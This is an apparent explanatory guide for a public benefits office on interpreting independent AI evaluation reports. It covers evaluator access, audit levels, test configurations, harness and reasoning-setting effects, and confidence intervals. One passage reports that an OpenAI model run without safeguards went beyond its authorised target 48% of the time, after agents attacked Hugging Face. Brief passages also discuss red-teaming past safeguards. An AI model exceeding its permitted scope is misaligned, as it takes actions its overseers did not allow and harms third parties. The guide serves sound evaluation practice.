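Access comes in roughly three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer can. That is enough to support a claim such as "220 of 250 correct". Grey-box access adds things customers don't get, such as details of the model's training or a version without safeguards. Evaluators need a version without safeguards to say what the model could do if someone got past them, and SecureBio requests such versions for this reason. White-box access extends to the weights, so an evaluator can retrain the model or examine its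 inner workings for abilities that prompting didn't bring out. It therefore gives the best support for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Better access makes an evaluator less likely to miss an ability the model has or to credit it with one it lacks. More time helps in the same way, especially when an evaluator claims that something is absent. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were unusual, since outside evaluators typically get limited time and access.

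Black-box access is enough to answer the benefits office's question. The office will use the ordinary product, so a test of that product may be more useful to it than a test with privileged access to an unreleased version. Limited access is a concern only if the report also makes claims about safety, such as that nobody can trick the model into revealing claimants' data.

Audits of developers need deeper access, because they cover a company's practices as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for such audits. AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a fixed period. It can support a claim about those systems during that period, presumably on the assumption that the developer was honest with the auditor. AAL-2 and AAL-3 are steps towards AAL-4, which is continuous verification designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.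 AAL-4 would support claims about how the company behaves from day to day.

According to RockCyber, a security consultancy, the paper sets AAL-1 as the minimum for any frontier developer, calls for the leading ones to reach AAL-2 soon, and describes the top two levels as not yet feasible. A buyer should therefore be very sceptical of a vendor that advertises AAL-3 or AAL-4. RockCyber also points out that most vendors aren't frontier developers, so the labels won't fit them. It advises buyers to ask instead whether the assessor used non-public information or only the marketing page that buyers can read themselves.

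### What laws and voluntary pledges add

Governments have begun to regulate evaluators, but the rules don't yet help buyers much. California went furthest in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other, AB 1405, creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reported in early October that a group of experts was due to advise in November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers and whether to define an adequate audit. The registry should eventually let a benefits office look up an evaluator, but a listing won't show whether a particular report is reliable.

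Illinois's SB 315 requires the yearly audits of large developers' compliance described earlier. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should give external evaluators appropriate access, but the code doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. The EU's AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report. The report covers models with systemic risk, meaning the most powerful ones, and is not binding.

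The US federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR reported that the steps are voluntary. Without uniform rules, evaluators still have much less power than the companies they evaluate. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September.

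Supporters of evaluation disagree about how much legal requirements would help. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy a law. Both could be right, since minimal testing required by law would be better than none but still less than thorough.

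Most of these measures concern how frontier developers act and the most serious risks. Rules on what documentation developers must give users may be more useful to the benefits office.

### Acting on the answers

Suppose the evaluator replies that its own staff chose the 250 tasks and that it tested the model through an ordinary customer account. It adds that the developer paid a fixed fee and could correct facts in the draft but not change findings. The office can then accept 220 as an honest count. If the evaluator also hopes to test the developer's next model, the office should still use the number but ignore any description of it as "strong" or "industry-leading".

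If the evaluator won't say who paid for the evaluation or who chose the tasks, the office should treat the 88% as the vendor's own figure. It may still be accurate, but the office should give it no extra weight for coming from a third party and should plan to rely more on a local test.

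## Finding out which configuration was tested

Even if the benefits office accepts 220 as an honest count, the count applies only to the configuration the evaluator tested. A vendor may sell several versions of a model under one name, and customers can run each version with different settings, instructions and limits. The office should write down exactly what the evaluator ran before comparing the test with its own plans. This mostly takes careful reading and a letter to the evaluator. Someone with technical skills can find out more if the evaluator has published its code or logs.

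### Twelve details to look for

Twelve details describe a configuration well enough for most purposes. Evaluators are more likely to give them in the methods section, a footnote or an appendix than in the summary.

Readers need the *exact model version* because one name can cover more than one version. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that different sources call gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 and OpenAI GPT-4. Only gpt-4-0613 refers to a fixed version. Readers also need the date of the test, since a company can change how it runs a model without changing the name.

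The *provider*, the company whose computers run the model, may be the developer or a cloud company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its July 2026 guide that a model's capabilities can differ materially between providers. One provider may accept shorter documents than another, or may save memory by storing the model's weights less precisely, which is called quantisation. Software bugs can also degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in its average score. The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with scores published by the developer or others, and to investigate any large difference. The office can ask whether the evaluator did this.

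The *reasoning setting* controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. A higher setting generally gives better results and costs more, so evaluators should report the setting next to the score.

*Sampling settings* control how random a model's answers are. The best known is temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. The Network points out that answers still vary when a test is repeated at temperature zero, partly because of how providers group requests for processing.

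*Prompts* often consist of a system prompt with standing instructions and a user prompt with the task. It helps to know both the wording and how the evaluator arrived at it. The Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

The *harness* may be a few lines of code that send a question and save the answer, or it may split long files, retry after errors and carry notes from one step to the next. A reader without technical training can ask for a two- or three-sentence description of it.

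*Tools* are things the model can use during the test, such as a calculator, a database or a search engine. Internet access is worth checking separately because a model that can search may find the test's answers online.

The evaluator should state the *budget* and explain how it counted tasks on which the model ran out.

Readers need to know how many *attempts* the model had at each task and how the evaluator combined the results. Suppose a model gets a task right once in five attempts. The task counts as a success under pass@5, which requires only one success in five. It counts as a failure if the evaluator takes the majority result, and as 0.2 if the evaluator takes the average. In the benefits office's report, the model had one attempt per task, so the evaluator had no results to combine.

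*Safeguards* may be on or off, and the evaluator should explain the choice. If testers tried to get past them, the report should include their methods and how well those worked, as far as is safe. A buyer of an ordinary product normally wants results with the safeguards on, because safeguards may cause refusals. A filter might block a claim file that describes domestic violence, for example.

The *scorer* may be an answer key, a person or another model. ISED calls for evaluators to disclose the rubric they gave human scorers, or the version and prompt of a model used as a judge. It also calls for them to report how far people checked the automatic scores. A model that counts refusals, for instance, may repeat the same mistake and skew the result in one direction.

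The last detail is the *version of the task set*, because test makers correct errors and add tasks. The Network recommends version numbers such as 1.0.0, in which the first figure changes with significant design changes, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. The part of the set that a score covers also matters. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to one subset, advanced mathematics, of one benchmark in the MATH family. Safety claims also depend on the choice of test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

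ISED also asks for the date and languages of the data, because some correct answers change with time and place. Its example is a question about who is prime minister of Canada. Benefits rules change too. If the income limit rose in April, an answer key from March will mark some correct decisions as wrong.

### What the published guidance asks for

Several bodies have published guidance on what evaluators should disclose. The guidance doesn't oblige an evaluator to answer a city office, but the office can cite it to show that its questions are normal.

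The American document is AI 800-2, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers language models and agents, and adoption is voluntary, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST wants evaluators to document what they are trying to measure and how people will use the results, to report uncertainty, and to avoid claims that go beyond the test, according to Smith's (2026) summary, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. Smith also reports that NIST considers the decision to allow internet access especially consequential and warns that a higher reasoning setting can inflate performance. In the same summary, NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with stable answers that evaluators can verify. Reading an amount off a form is much closer to that kind of task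 than drafting a letter for a caseworker to revise.

AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to the British AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's first guide, from July, still cited the draft. In November NIST opened another draft for comment, SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but it covers studies of how much AI helps people do things and doesn't replace AI 800-2. An evaluator that claims to follow AI 800-2 should therefore give the date of the version it used.

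The Network's guide has the most detail on settings. It recommends that evaluators record the version, provider, reasoning setting, sampling, prompts, safeguards, attempts and scorer with the logs. It also recommends recording a commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the test software. The guide excludes agent tests, so it has little on harnesses, tools and budgets. For those, the Network refers evaluators to AI 800-2 and to research on agents.

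ISED is less specific about settings but more demanding about scoring and data. It asks for the version, the temperature, the system and user prompts, and anything else that could change the result, but it doesn't mention the provider or the budget by name. It also offers a useful standard for sufficient disclosure. Others should be able either to repeat the test or to understand how it relates to their own use, and the benefits office only needs the second.

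STREAM, an earlier reporting standard that Reuel and colleagues compare with their own, is narrower. It covers chemical and biological tests and is mainly for developers reporting on their own models, though it is also meant to help outsiders judge whether those reports are detailed enough. A benefits office can ignore most of STREAM's subject matter, but its template is only three pages long, which suggests that reporting a test properly needn't take much work.

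ISED expects evaluators to use templates more, and cites one by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that wrote AI 800-2. ISED wants templates to remain flexible because a rigid form could encourage gaming. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so readers may need to search for its template under both names.

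The Network's guide is the best of the three to cite in a request about a test made of single questions and answers. ISED's post is better for questions about the scorer or the data, and AI 800-2 is the most relevant if the model worked as an agent.

### How often evaluators disclose these details

Evaluators leave out a lot of this information. The best evidence of this comes from Evaluation Cards, a study and public online tool. Its lead author also led the comparison of developers' and third parties' reports described earlier.

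Reuel and colleagues began with a systematic review of 748 candidate papers. They kept 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards, extracted 730 recommendations, and grouped these under five stages of an evaluation: design, preparation, execution, upkeep and publication. Between February and April 2026 they also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff at nine organisations, partly to learn which details they needed to use a result and which were merely useful.

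The tool combines published test results, descriptions of benchmarks and information about models. At the time of the study it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. For each result, it provides four kinds of signal:

- Reproducibility signals flag missing settings that someone would need to repeat the test, chiefly the temperature and related sampling settings, the maximum length of an answer, the prompt template and the reasoning setting.
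- Completeness is the share of the fields in the researchers' reporting scheme that the available documentation fills.
- Provenance covers who reported the result (the developer, a third party or the two together) and any known risks of the benchmark.
- Comparability signals flag differences in setup, and differences in score between versions of a test or between reporters.

Readers can view these signals in a research mode or a policy mode. The policy mode is for people who aren't researchers, so a manager at the benefits office would start there.

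At least one basic reproducibility field was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields in the scheme. Where developers and third parties both reported on the same thing, third parties filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and developers filled in 0.0%.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. A user who finds a gap in one report will therefore seldom find a second report to fill it, and where there are two, their scores often differ. The comparison between developers and third parties also uses at most the remaining 1.8% of pairs. The comparison is good evidence that developers seldom publish these settings in a form the tool can read, but the exact percentages could change a lot as more paired reports are published.

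The tool is also limited to what its sources contain. An evaluator may have reported the reasoning setting in a footnote that nobody entered into the database, so when a field is blank, it is worth checking the original report before writing to anyone. The results come from whichever organisations contributed them, so they are not a random sample of the field. A language model writes the benchmark descriptions from existing documentation. An automatic check compares them with the source material, but some errors may get through.

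The tool doesn't cover everything a buyer wants to know. Reuel and colleagues left out decisions that are seldom published, such as pilot runs and changes during a test. The reproducibility signal is based mainly on settings for producing an answer, so a result could pass that check without any description of the harness or tools. The office is unlikely to find the 250 document tasks in the tool if they are the evaluator's private set. The tool will be more useful if the vendor also quotes the model's scores on public benchmarks.

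Reuel and colleagues chose automatic extraction partly because earlier checklists asked evaluators to fill in another form, and few did. An evaluator may also ignore a blank form with twelve questions from the benefits office, so the office should find as many details as it can itself and ask only for the rest.

### Filling in the table for the benefits office

A procurement officer reads the whole report, including the footnotes, and records the configuration details it contains. If a detail is missing, the officer writes "not stated" rather than guessing from the vendor's default settings, since the evaluator may have changed them.

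| Detail | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Exact version and test date | Product name only; tested in September 2026. **Version not stated** |
| Provider | The developer's own service, through an ordinary customer account |
| Reasoning setting | **Not stated** |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0; everything else at the provider's defaults |
| Prompts | **Not stated** |
| Harness | A script that sent one document and one question at a time |
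| Tools | None, and no internet access |
| Budget | Up to 2,000 tokens per answer; unfinished answers counted as wrong |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Safeguards | On, as in the product customers buy |
| Scorer | An answer key written by the evaluator's staff |
| Task-set version | The evaluator's own 250 tasks, version 1.0, written in spring 2026 and not public |

The invented report is fairly good by the standards of the field, and it still has three gaps. The office can ask about all of them in a short letter:

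> We are considering this model for drafting benefit decision letters, and your result of 220 correct out of 250 is part of our evidence. Could you please tell us (1) the exact version of the model you tested, as the provider identifies it; (2) the reasoning setting you used, and whether you tried any others; and (3) the instructions you sent with each document, and whether you adjusted them on the 250 scored tasks? If you can't share the instructions, a description would help. If you can't answer a question, please tell us whether the information is confidential or you don't have it.

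An evaluator that followed the Network's guide will have recorded these details, so a reply shouldn't take long. If it shares the logs, someone with technical skills can look up the settings directly.

The last sentence of the letter is there because the two reasons for not answering mean different things. An evaluator that didn't record its own prompts can't repeat its own test, which raises doubts about how careful it was elsewhere. But the evaluator never has access to some information. For instance, an evaluator using an ordinary customer account may have no way to tell whether the provider quantised the model.

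If the evaluator doesn't answer, the office should assume the evaluator used whichever plausible settings would score higher than the office's own. It should assume the highest reasoning setting the product offers, and so not expect 88% at a lower one. It should also assume that the evaluator wrote detailed instructions and tuned them on the scored tasks, so the office's own first attempt at instructions will probably do less well.

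A missing version is harder to deal with, because there is no obvious worst case. The office can ask the vendor which versions customers could use in September 2026 and whether the one now on offer was among them. If the vendor can't confirm that it was, the office should treat the 88% as a result for a similar model and rely more on a local test.

These assumptions suit a buyer who fears that the model will perform worse than it did in the test. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with something dangerous should assume the opposite. An unstated reasoning setting might have been low and the prompts might have been crude, so the model could be more capable than it looked in the test.

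The office should record any assumption it makes in the table and label it as an assumption. Otherwise, a colleague who reads the table later may think the evaluator disclosed the "high reasoning setting".

### What evaluators may rightly withhold

Few of the twelve details fall under ISED's grounds for secrecy, which are dangerous content, attack methods and tasks that developers could train on. Knowing that an evaluator used the high reasoning setting and allowed one attempt per task doesn't help anyone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test. An evaluator can normally disclose the version, provider, settings, budget, attempts and kind of scorer even when every task is secret. A developer may have commercial reasons to keep details of an unreleased model private, as Anthropic argued over METR's report, but those reasons are much weaker for a product already on sale.

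Prompts are the hardest part of the configuration to disclose, since they can contain the task itself or an attack that works. An evaluator can remove the task text and share the standing instructions. If even those are sensitive, it can say how long they were, whether they included worked examples, and whether they covered what to do when a document was unclear. Instructions about unclear documents matter to the benefits office, which would rather have a model that reports a missing payslip than one that guesses.

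When tasks are secret, a good description can replace them. For example, Scale AI developed DualChem with CAISSI to test how models handle chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful ends. The company keeps the data private so that models won't have seen it in training. But FedScoop reported that the benchmark has 600 questions in areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and that experts chose them and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. It also summarised one question, about how to synthesise a protein. Readers can't check the answer key from this, but they can tell what the test is about and who is responsible for it.

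For attack methods, ISED suggests describing the data and setup in terms general enough that readers can't work out the attack. A city office can also ask whether a government institute has received the full details.

To detect contamination, ISED proposes that evaluators publish some of the tasks and hold back the rest as a control. If the hidden tasks are as hard as the published ones and the model does much worse on them, it has probably seen the published ones before. Evaluators still disagree about how much to hold back. ISED argues that it has to be a large share, because developers can use published tasks to generate similar ones for training.

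The benefits office doesn't need to see the 250 tasks, but it can push harder for the ordinary settings. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's potential impact, and a wrong decision letter can lead to someone losing their home. If an evaluator withholds the reasoning setting without giving a reason, the office should apply the cautious assumption and note the refusal beside that assumption.

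## Judging whether the result carries over to another configuration

Suppose the evaluator answers the benefits office's letter. It names the exact version it tested, which the vendor still sells, and explains that it used only the high reasoning setting. The vendor supplied the script that sent the documents and wrote the instructions that went with them. Nobody used the 250 scored tasks to adjust the script or the instructions.

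The office wants to run the model at the medium setting instead, to save money. Its IT department is also building a search tool so that the model can search a whole claim file for relevant information, whereas in the test the model received the right document with every question.

To judge how much of the 88% carries over, the office can compare the two configurations on each of the twelve details. For each difference, it notes whether its own setup will probably score higher or lower than the tested one, or could go either way. A procurement officer can do most of this, with help from whoever is building the office's harness. The office can rarely estimate how much a difference will change the score, because nearly all the measured effects come from other models on other tasks. Those measurements are still a good guide to which differences need attention.

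### Harness

In September 2026 the non-profit ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing them. It ran the model with two harnesses and published both results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "provider adapter".

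The harnesses differed mainly in what earlier information stayed available to the model. With the standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The adapter kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published two months earlier, explains why this matters. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched to compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's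 own test of Astra supports the same conclusion.

With effects this large, comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch story repeated it. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%.

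On most tests the harness matters less. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On 198 multiple-choice science questions, one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, a spread Epoch AI could not distinguish from chance.

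A harness therefore matters most when a model works through many steps and has to retain information from earlier ones. The script in the office's report sent one document and one question at a time, so the model had nothing to retain, and a gap like Astra's is unlikely. But the search tool will give the office's own task several steps, so the office can't assume that its harness will matter as little as the evaluator's did.

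### When a standard harness is the better guide

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because the standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

A buyer choosing between models will usually learn more from a score from the standard harness, especially if it plans to write its own software. A score from a vendor's best harness partly reflects the vendor's engineering, which a buyer who takes only the model won't get. Epoch AI also warns that evaluators who customise the harness for each model risk tuning it to the test.

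Standard harnesses also make it easier to follow a model from one release to the next, since developers tend to change their own setups. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic's method for running SWE-bench Verified changed. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks with three tools, including a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged the results of 25 trials. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that people compare such scores even though they come from fundamentally different conditions.

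Results from a strong harness are more useful to a buyer who will use the vendor's complete product. OpenAI recommends testing with its own settings, arguing that they match how people use ChatGPT and Codex, which is a fair argument for customers of those products. A standard harness can also understate what a model can do if the harness doesn't suit it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly says that a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

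The benefits office is writing its own harness, so if it were still choosing between two models, it should prefer a comparison that ran both on the same plain harness. But it has already chosen a model, so it should look for the test whose harness is most like the one its IT department will build.

### Budget

OpenAI's playbook for evaluators cites a test on the British AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. OpenAI writes that performance improved "by up to 59%" when AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. This could mean 59% more than before or 59 percentage points more. A model that had completed 10 of 32 steps would complete about 16 under the first reading and about 29 under the second.

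The 59% improvement is probably relative rather than a rise of 59 percentage points. AISI reports that on a range with 32 steps, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 22 on average and the next best completed 16. A rise of 59 percentage points would be about 19 steps, more than any model except Mythos Preview completed on average. A reader who sees "improved by 59%" in a vendor's brochure should ask for the scores before and after.

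The token budget can also change how capable a model looks when capability is measured in hours of human work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the leading models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human roughly 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, they reached the same success rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. These were hacking tasks, on which a model can try something and see whether it worked.

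The effect is much smaller on some other kinds of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models far larger inference budgets than usual on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The table shows the average gains on four of them.

| Benchmark | Budget raised from | To | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
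| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small partly because the starting token budget was already large, since AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, though, every model had levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

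Decision letters are more like HealthBench. Nobody tells the model whether a draft is right, so a bigger budget probably won't improve the letter much, but one that is too small could leave it unfinished. The evaluator's limit of 2,000 tokens per answer is plenty for a date or an amount, but a letter is longer, and some services count the model's reasoning towards the limit. The office should set its own limit high enough for the model to finish.

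The number of attempts is a separate part of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit repeatedly raised HealthBench scores by 14.2 points when they counted each model's best answer. Scores fell when they counted only the first or last answer, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The office will send one letter per claim, so a score based on the best of several attempts would have been too optimistic. The evaluator allowed one attempt, which matches the office's plan.

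### Reasoning setting

ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings with each harness, so its results show more directly than most how changing the setting can affect the score.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

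Lowering the reasoning setting from high to medium, as the office plans to do, reduced Astra's score by 16.2 points with the standard harness but only 1.5 with the adapter. The effect of one setting can therefore depend heavily on another, so adding up separate estimates for each difference would be misleading. Astra also did worse at the low setting than with no reasoning, so more reasoning wasn't always better.

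With the standard harness, the run at medium also cost ARC Prize more than the run at high ($48,090 versus $40,705). Lower settings are normally cheaper for single questions, but a model that reasons less at each step may need more steps. The office should compare the cost of finished letters at both settings before assuming that medium is cheaper.

Puzzle games are very different from claim files, so the 16.2 points don't predict how much performance the office would lose. The loss may be almost zero when the model copies an amount from a payslip, which probably needs little reasoning. It could be larger when the model must combine several documents with an eligibility rule.

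### Provider and serving software

Epoch AI ran several open models, whose weights anyone can download, through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or set a lower maximum length than they advertised. Others rejected requests because of heavy traffic. Epoch AI counted these as wrong answers in this experiment, but in its regular benchmarking it fixes such errors before publishing. In one case, the intermediary passing on requests didn't send the reasoning setting to the provider, so the model did equally well at low, medium and high. Providers also served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. OpenRouter, one of the intermediaries, paid for the experiments on its own platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

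In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) measured 19 services that offered the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. The services scored between 73.8 and 78.6 out of 100 on a mixture of tests. The six that stored the model's weights less precisely averaged 5.5 points below the rest on a set of mathematics problems. The paper gives the widest gap on a harder mathematics test as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, so its largest figures need confirmation.

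An average also doesn't show the limits on document length, which differed between providers in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026). A provider with a low limit might handle every document in a test but be unable to accept a long claim file.

Users who run an open model on their own computers face a similar problem with the software that runs it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same and changed only this software. One small model's score on school mathematics ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. Three of the other four models varied by less than half a percentage point on the same test, and no program gave the highest scores throughout. The models' ranking usually stayed the same, but two with similar scores could swap places. All five were much smaller than frontier models, so the sizes of these effects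 may not carry over.

Small changes in the software can also alter the wording of answers. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), replacing one software component changed the text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Differently worded answers can be equally correct, so a change in wording is weaker evidence of a problem than a lower score.

The benefits office will use the developer's own service, as the evaluator did, so it has no reason to expect the provider to change the result. If the city's rules on personal data later lead it to move to a cloud company, the office will have to reconsider. Some developers publish material for checking a provider, such as the reference scores and testing tool that come with Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

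### Safeguards

A test with the safeguards off measures the underlying model, but customers buy a product with the safeguards on. The product may score lower than the tested model on harmless tasks because it refuses some of them. If the safeguards work, it should also do less harm on dangerous tasks than the test suggests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI built the test after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The 48% describes the underlying model, so customers who used Sol with its safeguards may have seen a lower rate. OpenAI's wording also doesn't make clear whether Astra ran without safeguards. If Astra had them, they may account for part of the improvement.

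The evaluator ran the test with the safeguards on, but its 250 documents may have contained little that would trigger a filter. The benefits office can ask how many of the 30 failures were refusals and whether any of the documents dealt with sensitive subjects.

### Tested versions that differed from released ones

Sometimes the tested model differs from the released one. In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model's high rank on LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. That rank belonged to an experimental version adapted for conversation. The version Meta had released ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

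Different versions of a model can share a name even when nobody is trying to win a ranking. McFadyen and colleagues mention that AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's first published evaluation used the older one, and the newer one later became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. Someone who knew only the name could credit the older checkpoint with the newer one's success.

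Evaluators often test a model before its release, when the developer may still be changing it. If the test date is earlier than the release date, the buyer should ask whether the tested and released versions were identical. If they weren't, the released version could perform better or worse. The buyer can expect it to perform worse if the developer had adapted the tested version to that kind of test, as happened with Maverick.

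### Which conclusions survive in the benefits office

The office can now complete its comparison.

| Detail | In the test | In the office | Likely effect on the office's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, provider, safeguards, attempts | As reported | The same | None expected |
| Reasoning setting | High | Medium | Lower, by an unknown amount |
| Finding the document | The script supplied it | The model searches the claim file | Lower |
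| Instructions | Written by the vendor | Written by the office | Could go either way; probably lower at first |
| Budget | 2,000 tokens per answer | Not yet decided | Lower if the limit cuts letters short |

The search tool is probably the most serious difference, because it adds a new way to fail. If it finds the right document 95% of the time and the model reads documents as well as it did in the test, accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.88, or about 84%, before any loss from the medium setting. The 95% is a guess, and the office's IT department should measure the real figure separately by checking how often the tool returns the document a caseworker would have picked.

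The evaluation still shows that this version of the model can answer most questions about documents like the evaluator's when it receives the right document and uses the high reasoning setting, so the office has a good reason to keep considering the model.

Most of the differences are likely to lower accuracy, so the office should treat 88% as an optimistic figure, even for reading. If the evaluator also ran a rival model through the same script, a large lead by one model would probably hold in the office's setup, but a lead of a point or two might not. The report doesn't show that the model writes correct letters in any configuration.

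The office can also bring its own configuration closer to the tested one by paying for the high setting or having caseworkers attach the relevant documents to each request. If caseworkers already open those documents to check the draft, attaching them would take little extra time, and the office could do without the search tool at first.

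## Reading a score with its uncertainty

Even if the benefits office copied the evaluator's configuration exactly, it shouldn't expect the model to score 88% again. The evaluator could have written 250 different tasks of the same kind, and the model might have got 212 or 226 of those right. A confidence interval gives a range for the model's accuracy on all such tasks. ISED wants almost all evaluations to include one, but many don't. Anyone with a spreadsheet can calculate the basic interval from the number of correct answers and the number of tasks.

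### The interval around one score

If a model gets *x* tasks right out of *n*, the Wilson method gives this 95% interval:

(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

For a score of 220 out of 250, the square root is √(26.4 + 0.96), or 5.23. The lower end is (221.92 − 10.25) ÷ 253.84 and the upper end is (221.92 + 10.25) ÷ 253.84, so the interval is about 83% to 91%. A model with a true accuracy of 83% would average about 208 correct answers, and 220 would be near the top of the range expected from chance.

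The "95%" means that if evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true accuracy. If the office needs at least 80% accuracy on tasks like these, the result is good evidence that the model reaches it, but the result doesn't establish whether the model reaches 85%.

The same percentage can be much more or less certain, depending on the number of tasks:

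| Result | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 22 of 25 | 88% | 70% to 96% |
| 220 of 250 | 88% | 83% to 91% |
| 2,200 of 2,500 | 88% | 87% to 89% |

Many reports use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score as a proportion. For the office's report it gives 84% to 92%, which is close enough, but it does badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. The Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. The simple formula also gives an interval of zero width when a model gets everything right, even though a perfect score on 20 questions doesn't prove that the model never fails.

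Readers should check what a "±" in a report means. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error in brackets after the score. The standard error measures how much a score varies by chance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. A score of 220 out of 250 has a standard error of 2.1 points, so "88% (2.1%)" and "88% ± 4%" describe the same result.

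### When a test finds no failures

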